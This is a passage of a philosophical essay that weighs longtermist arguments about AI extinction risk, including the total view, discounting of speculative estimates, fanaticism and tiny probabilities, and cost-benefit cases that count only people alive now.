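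In the Truthdig essay, Torres compares another of Bostrom's estimates, 10^58 possible digital people, with the 1.3 billion people now living in multidimensional poverty. That is nearly 10^49 possible people for each poor person. Torres adds that, for a longtermist, the worst thing about an AI catastrophe would be that these possible people would never be born, not that the eight billion people now alive would die.

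Torres describes the implication accurately, at least for longtermists who hold the total view, and many readers will find it repellent. But those longtermists already accept it, so an opponent needs an argument against the total view itself. One argument is that failing to create someone harms nobody, because there is no one for whom the empty future is worse. Another is what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. If only total wellbeing matters, a vast enough population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one that flourishes. Brennan mentions that some people who are convinced of the risk from AI reject this conclusion.

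Rejecting the total view also raises difficulties. Most people think it would be wrong to create a child who will only suffer. If a possible child's misery is a reason against creating it, those who reject the total view have to explain why its happiness would not be a reason in favour. Philosophers have proposed explanations, but none is generally accepted. Torres may well be right that the total view is false, but pointing out its implications does not prove that it is.

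Brennan replies that common sense already cares about people who don't exist yet, because most victims of climate change have still to be born. This reply misses the point, because we can want to spare the people living on the coasts in a century from floods without thinking that the world improves whenever it contains more people. Climate policy also affects *which* people are born, which complicates matters but doesn't make the total view part of common sense. Brennan concedes elsewhere in the essay that Torres cares about future people, but the argument from the 10^58 figure also requires that bringing those people into existence count as a benefit on the same scale as saving lives.

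### Using the sum to excuse harm

Torres quotes Bostrom's remark that catastrophes which leave humanity's long-term future intact are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In another passage that Gebru and Torres cite, Bostrom says that a "giant massacre for man" could be a "small misstep for mankind". These sentences are ugly, but they compare the sizes of harms and don't imply that anyone may commit a massacre. The total view ranks outcomes. To conclude that a massacre is permissible, one must also assume that any act is allowed if it leads to the best outcome, and a longtermist can deny that.

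Neglect follows much more easily than harm. Money spent on AI research can't also buy bed nets, and the sum recommends the research.

The best evidence for Torres's charge comes from an exchange with Yudkowsky, who had endorsed military strikes on data centres even at the risk of nuclear war. Brennan answers that governments have weighed the risk of nuclear war against other dangers since 1945, and that NATO did so when it helped Ukraine. This is a reasonably good defence of the policy, because if AGI would kill everyone, a smaller risk of a war that kills many could be worth running for the sake of people now alive. But when someone asked Yudkowsky how many people may die to prevent AGI, he answered that there should be enough survivors to form "a viable reproductive population", with food and some room to spare. This would allow nearly all of the eight billion people now alive to die. That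 outcome differs from extinction mostly in the people who would live later, so Yudkowsky's limit on present deaths does depend on the distant future. This is a single remark, and it does not show that funders or governments reason the same way.

Brennan's wider defence is that longtermists behave moderately. The careers charity 80,000 Hours advises against harmful jobs, and Open Philanthropy divided its money between causes that help people now and causes that help later generations. Brennan compares this to picking the easy apples from many trees instead of stripping one. How well the comparison works depends on the numbers. If the earlier guess about $1,000 of AI safety research is right, then on Bostrom's cautious estimate the research would have to become about three million times less effective before a donor should switch to bed nets. On Thorstad's figures, it would have to become only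 two to seventeen times less effective. A mixed portfolio therefore makes sense on Thorstad's numbers but not on Bostrom's. Funders who accept Bostrom's numbers deserve credit for spreading their money anyway, but their moderation doesn't support the arithmetic.

Brennan also says that few people who work on AI do so because of a one-in-a-billion chance that it will arrive, and that philosophers treat arguments from tiny probabilities as paradoxes to be solved. This fairly describes why people think AI is dangerous, but the conference-goers Matthews met in 2015 were relying on a different tiny probability, the chance that their own efforts would make a difference.

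Torres also holds that the same vision leads some people to rush towards AGI and others to fear it. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* quotes Torres's judgement that accelerationists and effective altruists have visions of the future that are "more or less identical". Even if they do, the calculation supports delay more than haste. If humanity has a billion years ahead of it, waiting ten years for AGI loses about a hundred-millionth of the future, so the wait is worth it if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than one in a hundred million. Someone who trusted the calculation and thought AI even slightly dangerous should therefore accept a long delay, unless the delay increased some other risk. Brennan reports that Andreessen argues for haste because AI could help starving people and sick children, which is a present-day concern.

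### Whether talk of extinction is a distraction

Even if the arithmetic is correct, discussing it could do harm by drawing attention away from biased software, disinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The experiments had 3,000 participants in February 2024, 3,000 in May and 4,800 in June. All were American except for 1,500 Britons in the May study. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, while others read about its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines and opening lines in the style of the New York Times, so that the items differed in content but not in style.

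Reading about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause such catastrophes by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. It did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms, which every group rated as more likely than existential ones. In May, readers of the existential items rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which is the result that looks most like distraction. After correction for the number of tests, that drop was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and the larger June study found no drop.

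This is decent evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make people stop caring about bias, but we can infer little from it about legislatures and funders. A respondent can give every danger a high score, whereas a parliamentary committee has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question.

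The evidence on institutions is thinner. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) find the distraction argument largely unsupported. They note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk, that President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job losses, and that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so they have a stake in the debate. Their evidence refutes the claim that politicians ignored present harms, but it cannot show what politicians would have done, or how much money ethics groups would have received, had nobody talked about extinction. Swoboda and colleagues allow that there may be some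 trade-offs, since cleaning bias out of training data, for example, might do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that campaigns on the social effects of automated systems, says it takes long-term risks seriously, but objects that people who present AI as a saviour and people who present it as an existential threat both neglect the question of who is responsible for it (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*). A regulator could act on that complaint by making developers answer for what their systems do, without first estimating how many people will ever live.

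## Whether one may refuse to scale concern with speculative numbers

Scope insensitivity is the failure to care more about a problem when it affects many more people. Someone who would give the same amount whether a flood left 2,000 or 200,000 people homeless is ignoring a known difference in size. But nobody has counted 10^52 future lives. A critic of longtermism who won't care 10^36 times as much about that future as about one with 10^16 lives may simply not believe the number, which would not be scope insensitivity.

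Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, writes in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* (2014) that he wants to be someone who would happily pay $1 for a reliable 10/N chance of saving N lives, however large N is, but would refuse to give $1 to a stranger in the street who claimed to offer the same thing. Such a person is still sensitive to scope, because he acts on the number once he has good reason to trust it. It is hard to find a rule that gives both answers. People have tried discounting shaky estimates, ignoring tiny probabilities, capping value and declining to use numbers at all.

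### Discounting shaky estimates

In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky proposed that donors discount estimates of a charity's value by moving them towards what charities usually achieve, and moving them further when the evidence is weaker. By the same reasoning, a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars is probably worse than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75, because three reviews are weak evidence and few restaurants are that good. The website BeerAdvocate dealt with this by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66. Three five-star reviews then gave a beer a score of 3.97, and a hundred gave it 4.88.

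In his mathematical version, what you expect before seeing the estimate (the prior) follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. Someone then estimates an action's value at x, with a standard error that is also x, so the true figure could easily be 0 or 2x. Bayes's rule averages the prior mean and the estimate, weighting each by the inverse of its variance:

(0 × 1 + x × 1/x^2) / (1 + 1/x^2) = x/(1 + x^2).

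After the correction, an estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1, and an estimate of 1,000 becomes about 0.001. Above 1, a larger estimate therefore deserves less weight, so a mugger who threatens to harm a hundred people should worry you less than one who threatens to harm a single person. This result requires the error to grow with the estimate. If the standard error stayed at 1, the corrected value would be half the estimate and would keep rising with it.

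It also requires the thin tails of a normal distribution, where the probability density ten standard deviations from the mean is e^-50 (about 2 × 10^-22) times the density at the mean. At a thousand standard deviations the factor is e^-500,000, so the prior effectively rules out extraordinary actions before anyone looks at the evidence. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, illustrates the problem with a coin that always lands heads if an astronomically valuable future is real and we can save it, and is otherwise fair. Most people would start to change their minds after a few dozen heads, but overcoming a factor of e^-500,000 would take about 720,000 heads in a row.

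Fatter tails make the discount much milder. Suppose that every charity saves at least 10 lives per million dollars, and that the chance of saving X or more falls in proportion to X^-3/2. One charity in a thousand then saves at least 1,000 lives, and one in a million saves at least 100,000. The larger figure is 100 times the smaller but 1,000 times as rare, so evidence ten times as strong would give the two claims equal weight. If the chance falls more slowly than 1/X, the largest claims dominate the sum again despite the discount. Karnofsky agreed that the crucial question was whether the probability falls faster than the value rises.

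By 2014 Karnofsky denied that his argument needed a normal prior. He argued that an estimate so vague that it spreads from almost nothing to 10^49 lives, roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale, should hardly change even a modestly informative prior. But his worked example used medians, because fat-tailed distributions gave unrealistically high means. Expected value is a mean, and the case for astronomical stakes depends on the tail, which hardly affects the median. Karnofsky thought the same general points held for means, but he did not work through an example of this.

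Karnofsky is more persuasive when he separates how good an outcome could be from how good an action is in expectation. He would expect several of a naive investor's hundred investments to make enormous gains, yet he would give each one a negative expected value. Someone can likewise believe that humanity's future may be vast while doubting that a particular donation does much to secure it. Karnofsky never took his discount to rule out work on preventing extinction, which he had long considered a promising cause. He thought donors could justify backing a long shot once they knew the people and the issues well enough.

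### Ignoring very small probabilities

In *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen compares a charity that is certain to save one life with one that has a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 lives. The second saves ten lives in expectation, so a donor who maximises expected value must choose it, and will almost certainly save nobody. Fanaticism is the general view that any chance, however tiny, of a large enough good is better than a certain smaller good.

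One way to refuse to scale concern with speculative numbers is to treat small enough probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a letter of 1714. Smith (2014), in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?*, argues that rational people need not consider outcomes of arbitrarily low probability. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, would discount very small probabilities to zero whatever the stakes.

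Nobody has found a natural place for the threshold below which a probability may be ignored. As Thorstad notes in *The nontrivial probability gambit* (2025), the Marquis de Condorcet put it at around 10^-5, Émile Borel at 10^-6 and Monton at 5 × 10^-16. The choice of threshold matters for AI. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill think it plausible that a billion dollars of well-targeted spending would have at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. Spread evenly, that is 10^-11 for each $1,000. By Borel's standard, a government spending the whole billion should take the chance of success seriously, but each of a million donors giving $1,000 should ignore it. By Monton's standard, the donors should take it seriously too. Greaves and MacAskill add that people sensibly wear a helmet to cycle 35 miles, although the risk of death is only about one in a million.

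A rule that ignores outcomes below some probability threshold also gives different answers depending on how finely outcomes are divided. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine an even chance of ten more years of happy life. Those years could unfold in a vast number of slightly different ways, each with a probability below whatever threshold the rule sets. If each way counts as a separate outcome, the rule treats the offer as worthless.

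A repaired version of the rule ignores only the extremes. It ignores a very good outcome when the total chance of getting something at least that good is below the threshold. This solves the problem of the ten happy years, because the chances of all the variants add up. But a chance just under the threshold of improving 10^80 lives is then no better than a chance just over it of improving one life. The repaired rule also permits most of what it was meant to prevent. With a threshold of 0.00001, a 0.000011 chance of a large enough benefit still beats any certain good.

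### Putting a ceiling on value

Perhaps the trouble lies in letting value grow without limit. Beckstead and Thomas test that idea with a story about a devil at a deathbed. Suppose you hold a ticket for one certain year of happy life. The devil offers to multiply the prize by 10 and its probability by 0.99, and he repeats the offer after every trade. The first trade gives you a 99% chance of ten years, which looks excellent. After 100 trades you have a 37% chance of 10^100 years. After 1,000 trades the prize is 10^1000 years and your chance of getting it is 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. Each trade multiplied the expected number of years by 9.9, and you will almost certainly die tonight. (Their own version loses only 0.1% of the probability at each trade and runs to 50,000 trades.)

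If you would rather have kept the original ticket, you have to explain which trade you should have refused. Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has to accept one of three unattractive positions. A reckless theory, which is nearly the same as a fanatical one, prefers the last ticket to the first if the prize is large enough. A timid theory refuses some trade that lowers the probability of winning only slightly, however much larger the prize becomes. A theory that is neither reckless nor timid has to deny that a series of trades, each an improvement, must leave you better off overall.

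A ceiling on value leads to timidity. Such a ceiling is fairly plausible for one's own life, since after enough centuries additional years might add little. It is harder to believe that saving a person matters less because many other people are already safe. Beckstead and Thomas's 2020 draft includes a choice between two options whose outcomes depend on a coin toss. On heads, option A gives 10^10 happy years and option B gives 10^80. On tails, A gives one hour of misery and B gives two. If 10^10 happy years is already close to the ceiling, A is better, because the extra hour of misery outweighs all the additional happy years. Even more oddly, a ceiling on the world's total value makes relieving poverty on Earth almost worthless if enough good things have happened in distant galaxies.

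Defenders of a timid theory also can't reply that certainty is special. Suppose a raffle gives a 10% chance of winning, and a win saves 1,000 lives. It would clearly be better if a win saved 10,000 people 99% of the time and 999 people otherwise. Multiplying the larger number by ten and taking one from the smaller is an improvement for the same reason, and so is each repetition. After a thousand changes in total, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. A timid theory implies that some slight fall in probability of this kind can't be outweighed by any number of additional lives.

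Accepting fanaticism also leads to problems. A reckless theory ranks even the slightest chance of an infinite good above every finite good. Kosonen sets out several arguments for fanaticism that start from plausible principles, but some of the principles conflict. One is that uncertainty about a distant planet we cannot affect should make no difference to our choices. Another is that a gamble is better if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some. These two contradict each other in gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes. A person who stops somewhere in the devil's sequence therefore hasn't made a simple mistake, though nobody has given a satisfying account of where to stop.

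Even with a fairly low ceiling on the value of the future, AI research might be worth more than spending on bed nets. Suppose humanity's whole future counts for no more than 10^12 lives. If $1,000 of research lowers the risk of extinction by 10^-10, as in the earlier guess, it is worth up to 100 lives, compared with about 0.3 from bed nets. With a ceiling of 10^10, it is worth up to one life, and the comparison then depends on how much the research lowers the risk.

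### Declining to assign numbers

In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks When Values are Huge*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2024) draws a more radical conclusion from Beckstead and Thomas's paradox. He says that if decision theory leads to paradox or bad results, people can do without it, as they have for almost all of history. That is a reasonable attitude to a tool, but a donor with $1,000 still has to choose where to give it. Karnofsky, who also prefers intuition to very rough formulas, admits that trusting one's gut can be an excuse for believing what one wants, which outsiders can at least check for when the formula is explicit.

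A more disciplined way to refuse is to give a range of probabilities instead of a single number. In *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, the philosopher Adam Elga describes a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste from a bag, then a live jellyfish, then another tube of toothpaste. No single probability that the next object will be toothpaste seems right, and many philosophers would give a range, such as 10% to 80%. By one decision rule, an option is better than another only if it comes out better on every probability in the range.

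Suppose a $1,000 grant to AI research might do anything from raising the risk by 10^-11 to lowering it by 10^-10. With 10^16 future lives at stake, its expected effect runs from 100,000 lives lost to a million saved. Spending the same $1,000 on bed nets would save about 0.3 of a life, which falls inside that range, so neither option is better and the donor may choose either. She is therefore not required to fund the research, but she also has no reason to prefer the nets unless she adds another principle, such as a preference for proven results.

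Elga himself rejects probability ranges because they permit strange choices. In his example, one bet pays $15 if the next object is toothpaste and loses $10 otherwise, and a second bet has these payoffs reversed. Taking both guarantees a $5 profit. But someone whose probability for toothpaste ranges from 10% to 80% may turn down both when considering them one at a time, because each has a negative expected payoff at some probability in that range. Defenders of ranges can add a rule about planning ahead, but then the choices depend on more than the ranges.

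### A 1% chance of enormous stakes

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell thinks that refusing to quantify a possibility amounts to giving it zero weight, but the method of ranges shows that it need not. He makes a better argument, aimed at people who do assign probabilities, in a post called *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*. He argues that even 99% confidence in a model with low stakes is little reassurance, because if another model deserves 1% confidence and its stakes are enormous, the expected stakes are enormous too. He had in mind Thorstad's conclusion that the arguments for a coming era of safety were "inconclusive". Bentham's Bulldog had made a similar case with specific numbers.

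Thorstad answered both writers on 26 December 2025. He complains that they assign a "nontrivial" probability to an ambitious claim without giving substantial new evidence for it, which anyone can do. He invents a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols, and says he would happily give it a probability below 10^-100. Incompatible futures can't all have a 1% chance, since there are far more than a hundred of them. Longtermists also need several claims to be true together, namely that risk is startlingly high now, will fall by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and will then stay low without exception for perhaps a billion years. Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that their joint probability is near 1%, or even near 10^-15.

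In the comments, Chappell objected that Thorstad had misread him. He said that the 1% figure was only an illustration, and that his point was that a hypothesis shown to be "probably false" still affects an expected value. He is right about that point. Thorstad replied that academic readers already know how uncertainty works, and that he leaves them to choose their own probabilities. But a reader of his original paper could easily have concluded that unproven hypotheses should be set aside.

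However, Chappell's point does not justify the 1% figure, and Thorstad is right to ask for an argument. But the carols are a poor comparison. Another commenter, David Mathers, pointed out that people generally want humanity to survive and will work towards it, whereas hardly anyone will work towards compulsory carols. There are also many more ways for danger to decline than for everyone to end up tied to a chair. These differences justify giving lasting safety a much higher probability than the carols, but they don't show how high it should be.

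Thorstad's most useful reply is that the discounts multiply when an argument needs several speculative assumptions. In the earlier example, a 1% credence in lasting safety made a 10% cut in this century's risk worth 16,000 centuries of human life. If the argument needs a second assumption that also gets 1%, the value drops to 160 centuries. A third reduces it to 1.6 centuries and a fourth to 0.016, which is less than the tenth of a century that the cut is worth with no safe future.

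That calculation treats the assumptions as independent, but the truth of one may make others more likely. For example, an AI capable of ending the danger might also make digital minds possible. An estimate that starts from 10^52 lives can also be cut by many more factors of ten and still be large. The disagreement about probabilities therefore remains unresolved. It is fair to ask Thorstad for a reason to go as low as one in many millions, and to ask his opponents why each of their assumptions deserves as much as 1%.

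### Counting only people now alive

This dispute would matter little for AI risk if the lives of people alive today were enough to justify concern. There are about eight billion of them, so lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives in expectation, without counting digital minds or people in distant centuries.

Many experts think the risk is at least that large. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median answer was a 5% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Dario Amodei, who worked out the algebra behind Karnofsky's discount in 2011 and now heads Anthropic, said in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He did not say that this meant extinction, and such figures are judgements that can't be checked against a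 record of past catastrophes. Still, a 5% chance of everyone dying would mean 400 million expected deaths, which is enough to justify worry.

If a billion dollars lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, as Greaves and MacAskill suppose, it would save 80,000 present lives in expectation, supposing that the catastrophe would otherwise kill everyone. Each life would cost $12,500, nearly four times MacAskill's estimate of $3,400 for bed nets. Greaves and MacAskill meant 1 in 100,000 as a lower bound, and the earlier guess of a hundredth of a percentage point per billion dollars gives $1,250 per life. Anna Salamon, in a much older talk that *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* cites, estimated eight present lives saved per dollar. That is 100,000 times as many as Greaves and MacAskill's figure implies, although all three are sympathetic to the cause. A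 donor who counts only present lives could reasonably choose either the research or the nets.

Governments face an easier choice, because they already spend far more than $12,500 to save a life. American agencies value a life at roughly $10 million. If the United States counted only its own 340 million people, the same billion dollars would save about 3,400 of them, at around $300,000 each. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue more generally in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks, and that voters could accept such a policy, whereas strong longtermism would demand extreme sacrifices from them.

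The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar conclusion about AI in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American income for a year. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing the risk can be justified without giving any weight to future generations. His result depends on how much the spending would lower the risk.

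Leaving out future people can also strengthen the case for *building* advanced AI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom considers only the interests of people who already exist, all of whom will otherwise die. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. If superintelligence could cure ageing and disease, existing people might gain from accepting a high risk of catastrophe. For example, if they have 40 years left on average and a successful superintelligence would give them 400, building it would increase their expected years of life as long as the chance of it immediately killing everyone was below 90%. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, existing people do best by developing superintelligence quickly and pausing briefly before full deployment.

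Counting only present people also makes delay harder to justify. About 57 million people die each year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. If superintelligence would prevent those deaths, a ten-year wait has to lower the risk of extinction by about seven percentage points to save more present lives than it loses. When the sum includes a billion years of future people, a reduction of one in a hundred million is enough to justify the same wait. But Bostrom's figure of 400 years of life is also speculative, and a critic who rejects his 10^52 digital minds need not accept it. Without that gain, the case from present lives supports caution again.
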